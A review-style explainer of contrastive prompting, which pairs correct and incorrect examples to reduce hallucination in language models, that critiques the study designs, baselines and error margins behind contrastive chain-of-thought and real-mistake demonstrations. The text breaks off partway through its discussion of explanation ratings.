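# Contrastive prompting with correct and incorrect examples to reduce hallucination in large language models

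## What contrastive prompting is and what would show that it reduces hallucination

Contrastive prompting is a way of steering a large language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. The user starts the prompt, the text given to the model, with a few worked examples that include both right and wrong answers, labeled as such, and ends it with the real question. The hope is that including typical mistakes in the prompt will lead the model to make fewer of its own. The method makes the prompt longer, but it doesn't require retraining the model or having access to its internals.

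Researchers have mostly judged contrastive prompting by how many questions a model answers correctly. This doesn't show whether the model hallucinates less, because accuracy and hallucination don't always improve together.

### What counts as hallucination

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source in the prompt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a narrower definition, "plausible but false statements". *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) also includes content that the supplied context does not support.

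A factual error contradicts something that anyone can look up, as when a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia.

A fabrication is a person, source, event or meaning that the model has invented. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", another named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and all three were wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests for this behaviour with concepts that do not exist. Across six models, the hallucination rate was 33.4% for questions about what such a concept means and 16.2% for questions about whether it exists. Changing only the form of the question roughly doubled the rate, which is some reason to think that a prompt can affect hallucination.

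An answer is unfaithful when it does not match a source in the prompt, whether or not it is true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies this name when asked who holds the office today is faithful to the passage but wrong. The current holder's name would be the wrong answer if the question were who held the office according to the passage.

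Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, make much the same distinctions, using the terms factual contradiction, factual fabrication and context inconsistency, and note that one response can contain several types of error. The distinction matters for contrastive prompting because the examples have to show a particular type of mistake, and examples of wrong capital cities may do nothing to stop a model from inventing court cases.

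### How the prompt works

A prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, but it does change the output, because the model computes the probability of each next word from all the text before it. For example, if a prompt contains three questions with one-word answers, the model becomes much more likely to answer a fourth question with one word. Researchers call this adjustment in-context learning and each worked example in the prompt a demonstration.

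Let q be a question, a its right answer, w a wrong answer, and r an explanation of what is wrong with w. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, write the possible demonstrations like this:

| Demonstration | Contents | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| (q, a) | question, right answer | positive-only |
| (q, w, a) | question, wrong answer, right answer | contrastive |
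| (q, w, r, a) | question, wrong answer, explanation of the error, right answer | contrastive with explanation |

A full prompt consists of N demonstrations, followed by an instruction and the new question. Alazraki and colleagues used N = 8 on mathematics problems. One of their demonstrations is a problem about finding the number of calories in a box of four bags, with 20 cookies per bag and 20 calories per cookie. The wrong answer w divides the 400 calories in a bag by four to get 100. The right answer a multiplies 80 cookies by 20 to get 1,600. The explanation r, if the prompt includes one, is that the wrong answer divides by the number of bags instead of multiplying.

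The same forms work for facts. Take the question of what the capital of Turkey is. A positive-only prompt might read, in full:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Correct answer: Canberra
Question: What is the capital of Brazil?
Correct answer: Brasília
Question: What is the capital of Canada?
Correct answer: Ottawa
Question: What is the capital of Turkey?
Correct answer:
```

And a contrastive prompt:

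```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Incorrect answer: Sydney
Correct answer: Canberra
Question: What is the capital of Brazil?
Incorrect answer: Rio de Janeiro
Correct answer: Brasília
Question: What is the capital of Turkey?
Correct answer:
```

Each prompt has six lines of demonstrations and leaves the last answer for the model to fill in. Adding a line after "Sydney", such as "Explanation: Sydney is the largest city, but Parliament sits in Canberra", would change the first contrastive demonstration from (q, w, a) to (q, w, r, a).

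Suppose a model asked for the capital of Turkey leans towards Istanbul, the largest city, instead of Ankara. The positive-only prompt lists three capitals that are less famous than another city in the same country, and the model may or may not pick up the pattern. The contrastive prompt also includes the more famous city each time and marks it as wrong. If the probability of "Istanbul" is lower with the contrastive prompt than with the positive-only prompt, the wrong answers have helped in a way that one more right answer did not. The pattern could also cause errors, since a model that had learned to avoid the most famous city would get the capital of France wrong.

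Neither prompt contains any facts about Turkey, so either can help only if the model already learned the answer in training, and often it has not. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically, in a simplified setting, that next-word training produces errors on facts with too little support in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model fresh from this training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Examples of other people's birthdays, right or wrong, will not supply the missing date. A prompt could still encourage abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", but neither prompt above includes an example of this.

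### Contrastive learning and contrastive decoding

Two other methods are also called contrastive. One of them, contrastive learning, changes the model's weights, so the prompt needs no examples. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, took true statements and replaced a detail in each with a false one. For example, they changed the birthplace of the footballer Thierry Henry from Paris to "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". They then trained the model further to raise the probability it gave the true words and lower the probability it gave the false ones.

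Contrastive decoding compares two sets of output probabilities each time the model chooses a word, without changing the model's weights. In *Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* (Lv, Feng and Xie, 2024), the model runs once under a prompt that asks for careful, factual answers and once under a prompt that asks for wrong ones. Each candidate word gets the score log p − β log q, where p is its probability under the factual prompt, q is its probability under the hallucination prompt, and β, set at 0.5, controls the strength of the correction. For example, if "Istanbul" has p = 0.45 and q = 0.81, and "Ankara" has p = 0.40 and q = 0.16, the factual prompt alone would yield Istanbul. With β at 0.5, the score ranks words by p divided by the square root of q, which is 0.5 for Istanbul and 1.0 for Ankara, so the model chooses Ankara. Contrastive prompting instead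 puts right and wrong answers together in one prompt, runs the model once, and uses the output unchanged, so it works even with a chatbot that returns only text.

### What a fair test requires

A study would show that contrastive prompting reduces hallucination if it compared the contrastive prompt with a prompt of equal length with only correct examples, kept the test questions out of the examples, used enough questions to rule out chance, and counted wrong answers separately from abstentions.

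Adding wrong answers makes a prompt longer, and a longer prompt can help by itself. Alazraki and colleagues controlled for this by raising the number of correct examples in the positive-only prompt from eight to fourteen. This made the two prompts about equally long. It also made the positive-only prompt harder to beat, because it gave the model six extra problems to learn from. Comparing a contrastive prompt with a bare question doesn't show whether the wrong answers helped or whether any examples would have.

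Research on contrastive decoding shows how weak controls can mislead. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) looked at models that describe images, where a common hallucination is an object that is not in the picture. When the study replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of matching statistics, the noise scored better than the contrastive methods. The improvement in the descriptions therefore did not come from information about which objects were real.

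If test questions appear among the examples, a model may copy the answers straight from its prompt. Alazraki and colleagues took their demonstrations from the training portion of each problem set and their test questions from the test portion. Results can also be biased when researchers try many versions on the test questions and report the best. Liu and colleagues, who combined several AI judges to detect hallucinations, chose the best of 36 settings on the same items that they used for scoring. They called the result optimistic and repeated the choice on separate portions of the data to estimate by how much. The same problem arises when someone tries twenty sets of wrong answers on the test questions and keeps the most effective one.

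Chance is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a model gives 40 wrong answers to 100 questions under one prompt and 43 under another. If the two counts are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way, and a difference of three points means nothing. With 4,326 questions, the size of a widely used set of short factual questions named SimpleQA, the margin shrinks to about two points, and the same difference would be hard to put down to luck. Giving both prompts the same questions usually narrows the margin further. Liu and colleagues did this with their judges, and estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the items at random 2,000 times. On 2,675 items one judge led another by 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.6, which is no evidence of a lead. On another task, with 2,294 items,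 the lead was 9.3 points and the interval ran from 7.2 to 11.5.

Even a study that meets every criterion is mainly evidence about the kind of question it tested. The demonstration's answer of 100 calories fits the broad definition of hallucination because it is a false claim presented as fact. But the question contained all the necessary numbers, and the error came from choosing the wrong operation. A prompt that prevents this kind of error may not stop a model from inventing facts such as birthdays.

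### Why accuracy is not enough

The fourth requirement, separate counts for wrong answers and abstentions, is the one that changes conclusions most. Take 100 questions and two prompts, with invented results:

| | Positive-only prompt | Contrastive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 43 |
| Declined | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 50% | 55% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 40% | 43% |
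| Wrong, of questions answered | 44.4% | 43.9% |

The contrastive prompt raises accuracy by five points, but it also increases hallucination, with three more false answers per hundred questions asked. The last row can hide this increase because it covers only the questions that the model answered, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell slightly. Huang therefore distinguishes coverage (the share of questions that the model answers, here 90% and 98%), the error rate among answered questions, and the error rate per question asked, which is the product of the first two.

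Whether this change is for the worse depends on how much harm a false answer does. With the contrastive prompt, the model gave eight fewer abstentions, five more right answers and three more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, the score changes by 5 − 3L, which is a gain only if L is below about 1.67. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and they propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can decline more often when errors are more harmful.

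Real results follow the same pattern. OpenAI reported SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was two points more accurate but gave nearly three times as many false answers. Huang cites a similar case from DoLa, a form of contrastive decoding that compares a model's later and earlier layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true, whether informative or not, fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

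Refusals can also make a method look better than it is. Lv and colleagues counted refusals as truthful, and their contrastive decoding raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 33.9% with the factual prompt alone to 38.9%. The share both truthful and informative rose only from 30.6% to 32.4%, and they attribute the loss of informativeness largely to the model's frequent "I have no comment". Replacing a false answer with a refusal does reduce hallucination, but *PhantomBench* found that models which often decline questions about non-existent concepts also tend to decline relatively often when the concept exists. A study therefore has to report right answers alongside wrong ones, because a prompt that made a model refuse every question would produce no wrong answers.

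Grading errors can also distort the count of wrong answers. Many tests mark an answer wrong unless it exactly matches a listed one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination, because the answer may be valid but missing from the list.

### How often leading models hallucinate now

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 to test factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate uses another denominator, dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. On the invented figures above, this rate would rise from 80% to 96%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4% each. When these models did not give a right answer, they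 almost always declined or gave a partial one.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12 questions in every 100 wrong, more than half of the 21 it did not answer correctly. So the most accurate model on the test is far from being the one that hallucinates least.

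Both results are much better than those of a year earlier. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), where the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, tied at 39% accuracy. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, or roughly 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. The current version of the test has dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison if anything understates the improvement. This improvement leaves a contrastive prompt fewer errors to remove, and a gain on a model from 2024 or 2025 may not carry over to current models.

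## Pairing correct reasoning with scrambled reasoning

A language model often does better on a question with several steps if it writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Prompts usually elicit this by including reasoning in their demonstrations. In 2022, researchers found that unsound reasoning in the demonstrations worked nearly as well as sound reasoning. This surprising result led to contrastive chain-of-thought, which pairs each correct explanation with a scrambled copy of it.

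### Invalid demonstrations that still worked

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in every demonstration so that it no longer led to the answer. They tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two facts. One of the factual demonstrations asks why the founder of Versus died. To answer it, a model has to recall that Gianni Versace founded this fashion label and then that he died in a shooting.

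With demonstrations that contained only answers, the model solved 15.4% of the GSM8K problems. Valid reasoning raised this to 48.5%, and invalid reasoning to 39.5%. For Bamboogle, Wang and colleagues measured how much the words in the model's answer overlapped with those in the correct answer. The scores were 20.6 with answers only, 45.2 with valid reasoning and 39.4 with invalid reasoning. On both sets, invalid reasoning gave about three quarters of the improvement that valid reasoning did.

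The model did not imitate the bad reasoning. When it reached the right answer, its steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reason during training, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it the form an answer should take.

Later studies support this finding. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on 23 harder tasks with Codex, another OpenAI model, and invalid reasoning again worked nearly as well as valid reasoning. They also found mistakes in demonstrations that earlier researchers had considered valid, including one that gave −61 × −3 as 123. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid arithmetic demonstrations on newer models. ChatGPT scored 79.2% on GSM8K with invalid reasoning and 77.3% with valid reasoning, while GPT-4 scored 89.5% and 89.8%, respectively.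 *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found a similar pattern in training, where models trained on incorrect reasoning reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on correct reasoning.

Errors can still lower accuracy when a model depends on the demonstrations to learn the task. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, gave GPT-3.5 addition problems in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. With three clean demonstrations, it got 46.4% right. When they inserted false steps into the reasoning but left the final answers correct, accuracy fell to 13.1% on average. It fell less, to 34.5%, when they gave each demonstration the reasoning from a different one. None of these prompts marked which steps were wrong.

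### Five kinds of wrong explanation

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether invalid reasoning could help if the prompt also contained the valid reasoning and labeled each. They borrowed two terms from Wang and colleagues. Bridging objects are the names, numbers or equations that the reasoning uses to reach the answer, and language templates are the words around them. In "Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah", the two names are the bridging objects and "was the father of" is the template.

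Either component can be incoherent (in the wrong order) or irrelevant (about something other than the question), which makes four kinds of wrong explanation. In the fifth kind, which Chia and colleagues call invalid reasoning, the steps are in order and on topic but do not support the conclusion. The table gives an example of each kind for the question of who was the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a king of Gorkha. The last two columns give the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly when the prompt paired valid explanations with wrong ones of that kind.

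| Wrong explanation | Example, shortened | Bamboogle | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chain of thought) | Dambar was Krishna's father; Rudra was Krishna's child; so Rudra | 40.8 | 69.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | Dambar was king of Gorkha; Dravya founded Gorkha; Dravya had a child, Rudra; so Rudra | 45.6 | 76.0 |
| Incoherent objects | Krishna was Rudra's father; Dambar was Krishna's child; so Rudra | 53.6 | 79.6 |
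| Incoherent language | Dambar was Krishna's child; Rudra was Krishna's father; so Rudra | 52.8 | 78.8 |
| Irrelevant objects | Metis was David's father; Randall was David's child; so Randall | 48.8 | 79.8 |
| Irrelevant language | Dambar's husband is Krishna; Krishna's brother is Rudra; so the brother-in-law is Rudra | 49.6 | 80.2 |

All five kinds scored higher than ordinary chain of thought. Incoherent objects had the highest average across the two sets, so Chia and colleagues based their method on them.

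### How the scrambling works

Writing wrong explanations by hand takes time, so the method makes them automatically. A program marks the names, numbers and equations in the correct explanation, and the method then shuffles them at random among the marked positions, leaving the other words in place.

One correct explanation is "Dambar was the father of Krishna. Rudra was the child of Krishna." Shuffling the names produces "Krishna was the father of Rudra. Dambar was the child of Krishna." The first sentence is still true, but the second reverses the relation between Dambar and Krishna. The shuffled example keeps the correct answer, Rudra Shah.

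One arithmetic demonstration asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The correct explanation has the steps 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 52 = 624. The scrambled one starts with 12 × 52 = 624 and ends with 12 pages a year. Every equation in it is correct, but each is attached to the wrong quantity, so the final answer is wrong.

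Each demonstration in the finished prompt has the form (Q, T₊, A₊, T₋, A₋), where Q is the question, T₊ and A₊ are the correct reasoning and answer, and T₋ and A₋ are the scrambled ones. The correct version comes first, under the label "Explanation", and the scrambled version follows under "Wrong Explanation".

### The results

Chia and colleagues tested the method on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with four demonstrations per prompt and at most 500 questions from each of seven datasets. Two of the datasets, Bamboogle and StrategyQA, are factual. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

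They also combined the prompts with self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is taken as the final one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Bamboogle | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (answers without reasoning) | 12.0 | 59.4 |
| Chain of thought | 40.8 | 55.8 |
| Contrastive chain of thought | 56.8 | 66.2 |
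| Chain of thought, self-consistency | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Contrastive chain of thought, self-consistency | 58.4 | 69.6 |

On the five arithmetic sets, the contrastive prompt scored between 4 and 14 points higher than ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 69.2% to 79.0%. When both methods used self-consistency, the arithmetic gains were between 14 and 16 points. On the factual sets, adding self-consistency to the contrastive prompt helped little, and the 1.6-point gain on Bamboogle amounts to two questions.

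### How much of the gain is real

The gain on Bamboogle is the largest of the seven, but it was measured on the fewest questions. Ordinary chain of thought got 51 of the 125 right, and the contrastive prompt got 71. This is a gain of 16 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 28 points. On StrategyQA, with 500 questions, the gain is 10.4 points, with a margin of error of 6.

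The Bamboogle figure is probably also a little too high, because Chia and colleagues picked the best of five kinds of wrong explanation partly by their scores on Bamboogle, then reported the method's result on the same 125 questions. They didn't use StrategyQA to make the choice, so this bias doesn't affect its gain.

A bigger problem is that the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was weak. On StrategyQA, where guessing would get about half the questions right, it scored 55.8%, below plain prompting at 59.4%. Plain prompting also did better on two of the arithmetic sets, SVAMP and ASDIV. It is not so strange for reasoning to be of little use on a factual set, since *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that on three open models it added 54 to 68 points in mathematics but at most 4.6 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. But measured against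 plain prompting, the contrastive prompt's lead on StrategyQA falls from 10.4 points to 6.8, which is only just distinguishable from zero given a margin of error of 6 points.

Other studies of the same family of models suggest that the baseline was too low in arithmetic as well. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo without demonstrations, adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

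| | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chia and colleagues, chain of thought | 69.2 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Chia and colleagues, contrastive | 79.0 | 81.6 | 66.2 |
| Liang and colleagues, no demonstrations | 78.3 | 81.8 | 66.1 |

The two studies used different samples of questions and perhaps different versions of the model, so the close agreement between their results is partly luck. Still, one short sentence did about as well as four pairs of right and wrong explanations. ChatGPT's score of 79.2% on GSM8K with only invalid demonstrations supports the same conclusion. Most likely, Chia and colleagues' ordinary demonstrations lowered the model's accuracy, for reasons that are unclear, and the contrastive prompt restored it to its usual level.

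Chia and colleagues also did not run a positive-only prompt of equal length, although their contrastive prompt contains two explanations per question instead of one. On Zhou and colleagues' base-9 problems, increasing the number of clean demonstrations from two to four raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 38.3% to 50.8%. Extra examples probably help more there than on Bamboogle because the problems are unfamiliar to the model, but this gain from correct examples alone is as large as most of the gains that Chia and colleagues attribute to contrast.

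The study measured only right answers, which does not show how often the model hallucinated. The 54 Bamboogle questions it did not get right with the contrastive prompt could include any mixture of false answers and abstentions. On StrategyQA, nearly every answer that is not right is presumably a false "yes" or "no", so false answers probably fell, but a correct "yes" can still rest on an invented fact. The paper's introduction mentions an analysis in which the reasoning itself contained fewer errors, but the paper gives no figures.

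Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring this. On Bamboogle, they checked whether the model named the right intermediate people and things, such as the founder in the question about Versus. The model named 45.2% of them with valid demonstrations and 44.4% with invalid ones. This measure detects a missing or wrong link even when the final answer is right, but not an invented detail elsewhere in the reasoning.

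### What a model could learn from scrambled text

A scrambled explanation contains no facts that the correct one lacks. In the Dambar Shah example, it does not contain a wrong answer either, since "Rudra Shah" is the answer under both labels. If such a demonstration helps, it must do so in some way other than warning against a particular false claim.

Pairing correct and scrambled reasoning may draw the model's attention to the order of the steps. The right and wrong versions contain the same names and phrases and differ only in who stands in which relation to whom. A model that learned this difference might be less likely to confuse a father with a son, or to skip the middle step in a two-step question. This would be useful on Bamboogle, where the model has to find the right link before it can find the answer.

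However, wrong explanations whose steps were in order helped too. The one about Metis, David and Randall is orderly but concerns the wrong family. On GSM8K, wrong explanations with irrelevant numbers or irrelevant wording did slightly better than shuffled ones. Almost any second explanation labeled "wrong" may lead the model to reason more carefully or write out more of its reasoning. The longer prompt alone could also explain these results.

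The row for invalid reasoning is the most relevant to reducing hallucination, because these explanations most resemble real factual errors. Wang and colleagues' version of the Versus question states that Versus began in 2009, that Michael Jackson died of intoxication in 2009, and that the founder of Versus therefore died of intoxication. Each sentence is fluent, but the conclusion is false. One of their shuffled demonstrations, by contrast, includes the line "The director of British is Spanish," which no competent model would write.

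Yet the realistic errors helped least. On Bamboogle they brought the score to 45.6%, six more right answers than ordinary chain of thought, which is well within the range of chance. Shuffled objects led to ten more right answers than realistic errors, but this 8-point difference has a margin of error of 12 points and could also be chance. On GSM8K, invalid reasoning was again the weakest of the five, by 2.8 points. The data do not establish that scrambled text works better than plausible mistakes, and they offer very little support for the idea that a model shown plausible false claims will make fewer of them.

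Researchers who train models on contrasting examples sometimes rule out scrambled text for this reason. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) requires its wrong reasoning to be believable, so that the model learns to detect subtle errors rather than formatting faults. Chia and colleagues use scrambled text instead, which is more convenient because no one has to invent a mistake.

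Chia and colleagues did not test two prompts that would have helped show what the model was learning. One would swap the labels, so that "Wrong Explanation" stood above the correct text. The other would replace the scrambled explanation with a second correct one in different words. If accuracy on Bamboogle stayed at 56.8% with either prompt, the contrast between right and wrong could not be the cause.

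Some evidence suggests that scrambled reasoning helps only when the prompt also includes the correct version. Wang and colleagues tested explanations with shuffled names, without a label or the correct explanation beside them. On Bamboogle, the score of text-davinci-002 fell from 45.2 to 37.4. The score of PaLM, a Google model, fell from 54.8 to 25.7, which was lower than its score with no reasoning in the prompt. The later text-davinci-003 lost only about four points.

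### Attempts to repeat the result

Zhou and colleagues included contrastive chain-of-thought among the methods they compared, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They adapted it to their own examples and tasks, so this is a looser test than an exact repeat. They asked 300 questions per task, five times each. These are the results with clean examples:

| Task | Chain of thought | Contrastive |
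|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| Turning commands into action sequences | 32.7 | 37.8 |
| The same, with longer sequences | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Family relations | 45.7 | 48.3 |

The average gain is about one point, compared with eleven in the original study. The family questions, such as who someone's aunt's sister's mother is, are the most similar to the Dambar Shah example, and the gain on them was 2.6 points. They require no knowledge of real people, so even this result is evidence about reasoning more than factual recall.

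Liang and colleagues ran a test with a better control, though it used the model's real mistakes instead of scrambled text. Both prompts contained two examples. The contrastive prompt paired a correct example with an incorrect one and included an instruction to learn from the first and avoid the errors of the second, while the control prompt used two correct examples. Over seven sets of questions, the contrastive prompt tied on three and lost on four, including StrategyQA (61.8% against 63.1%) and GSM8K (71.7% against 73.1%).

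Gains from prompting are often hard to reproduce on other models. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and found that the largest improvement on any set, with all models combined, was 2.78 points, too small to rule out chance. This may be partly because newer models tend to reason step by step without being asked.

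Both tests of contrastive chain-of-thought used versions of GPT-3.5, and no one appears to have published a test of scrambled explanations on a model from 2025 or 2026. A large effect on such a model would be surprising, because GPT-4's score on GSM8K changed by only 0.3 points when invalid demonstrations replaced all the valid ones in the prompt.

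## Pairing correct answers with real mistakes, with and without explanations

Scrambled reasoning is easy to produce, but it rarely looks like the errors that models make. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki and colleagues instead put real mistakes in the prompt and asked whether a wrong answer needs an explanation of what is wrong with it. Their results in mathematics mostly suggested that it doesn't, although most earlier researchers had assumed that it does.

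### How the researchers built the prompts

The study compared a positive-only prompt with two contrastive prompts, one that explained the errors (explained pairs) and one that didn't (unexplained pairs). Each prompt had eight demonstrations.

Alazraki and colleagues collected wrong answers by running three weaker models, LLaMA 30B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on training questions. They kept the first eight complete answers whose final number was wrong. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and also wrote correct solutions for the problem sets that lacked them. The researchers checked both.

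In one demonstration, Bill buys 50 donuts and eats 2, a secretary takes 4, and his coworkers steal half of the rest. In the correct answer, 44 donuts remain before the theft and 22 after it. The wrong answer contains a mistake that a person in a hurry could make, in which the coworkers steal 25, half of the original box, and Bill is left with 23.

Believable errors like this one may be more useful than crude ones. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write coherent solutions with wrong final answers, then used these solutions as examples to avoid when training three other models. This raised average scores more than using ordinary wrong answers did. However, prompting may work differently from training.

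### The models and the four tasks

Alazraki and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024. Four were versions of Cohere's Command: Command R, the larger Command R+, and an updated "Refresh" version of each. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere. The other three models were Llama 3 70B, WizardLM and Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express, which was by far the weakest.

The questions came from GSM8K and three other datasets. ASDiv combines arithmetic with some algebra and geometry. AQuA has algebra problems like those in postgraduate admissions tests, used here without their multiple-choice options. PRM800K has competition problems, along with human judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions.

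Each model had to label a complete answer as right or wrong, correct a wrong answer, and solve a new problem. On PRM800K it also had to label individual steps. Only the instruction after the demonstrations changed between tasks. There were 13 combinations of task and problem set, or 91 across the seven models.

### Where the unexplained pairs won and lost

Unexplained pairs scored higher than the positive-only prompt in 85% of the 91 cases, and higher than explained pairs in 88%. The average gains, in points, varied by task:

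| Task | Gain over positive-only | Gain over explained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Label an answer | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Edit a wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Solve a new problem | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The gain was smallest on solving, the task most like ordinary chatbot use. In the other tasks, the model receives an answer to judge or repair. A positive-only prompt is at a disadvantage there because it contains no wrong answers.

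The next table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved, first with the positive-only prompt and then with unexplained pairs.

| Model | GSM8K | ASDiv | AQuA | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91.8 → 93.3 | 90.8 → 91.1 | 55.8 → 56.4 | 43.9 → 48.4 |
| Command R | 63.1 → 60.5 | 77.6 → 70.1 | 21.9 → 19.1 | 13.3 → 14.8 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 → 79.9 | 81.7 → 85.3 | 32.0 → 35.8 | 23.9 → 21.1 |
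| Command R Refresh | 78.9 → 79.2 | 84.5 → 84.8 | 35.3 → 40.5 | 30.6 → 32.1 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 → 86.3 | 89.4 → 90.4 | 44.5 → 47.8 | 31.9 → 29.7 |
| Titan | 29.7 → 34.7 | 61.2 → 62.8 | 7.9 → 11.0 | 5.4 → 5.8 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 → 91.5 | 90.9 → 90.6 | 59.1 → 62.1 | 60.3 → 61.1 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 28 cases, but 12 of these gains were below two points. The two largest, each above ten points, were on GSM8K with the two versions of Command R+. Without them, the average gain would fall from 1.6 points to 0.9.

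Command R did worse on three of the four sets, and its loss of 7.5 points on ASDiv is the largest in the table, but its Refresh version didn't lose points on any set. Both versions of Command R+ lost two or three points on PRM800K, while Llama 3 70B gained 4.5. It would have been hard to predict from a model's size or general ability whether the wrong answers would help it.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the researchers used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the margin of error is about 3.3 points for Command R+, far less than its gain, and about 3.7 points for Command R, more than its loss of 2.6. The scores are averages over five runs, but every run used the same eight demonstrations, so the averages do not show how much the results depend on which eight mistakes happened to come first.

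The labeling results varied even more. On PRM800K, pairs without explanations lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 31.7 to 19.2 and Titan's from 67.2 to 45.7. They raised Command R's score from 21.4 to 56.0 and Command R+'s from 16.1 to 59.5. These two increases account for half of the average labeling gain over all models and sets.

The measure, a weighted F1 score, makes such jumps hard to interpret. It runs from 0 to 100, and random labels would score about 50, so a model that scores 16 is mostly giving the wrong label. If 70 of 100 answers were wrong, labeling them all "correct" would score about 14, and labeling them all "wrong" would score about 58. A model could therefore make most of the jump from 16 to 60 by changing its usual label, without getting any better at finding errors.

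### Would more correct answers have worked as well?

Pairs without explanations also did better on average than the positive-only prompt lengthened to fourteen correct examples. They scored higher on every problem set, often by more than three points, except for a tie at labeling answers on AQuA.

Alazraki and colleagues also tried giving two correct solutions to each of the eight questions. They ran this control, which the study of scrambled reasoning lacked, only on Command R+. Pairs of correct and incorrect answers without explanations scored 1.5 points higher than the control at labeling and 4.4 points higher on editing and solving combined.

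These controls make it unlikely that length alone explains the benefit. But both comparisons average results from editing and solving, and unexplained pairs had helped much more with editing. A prompt that shows a wrong answer followed by a right one closely resembles the editing task. The averages therefore don't show how much more wrong answers help than extra correct ones when a model has to solve a new problem.

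### Why explanations might hurt

When solving problems, models shown pairs of correct and incorrect answers with explanations scored about 0.3 points lower on average than models shown only correct answers. Alazraki and colleagues propose that a model can infer the reason for an error by comparing the two answers, and that a written explanation ties the model too closely to the examples.

To test the first part of this account, they had models explain errors in new GSM8K answers. Four annotators, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation, rated 100 explanations per prompt from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 0.68 with the positive-only prompt, 0.98 with unexplained pairs and 1.01 with explained pairs. Adding eight explanations to the pairs in the prompt therefore raised the average by only 0.03.

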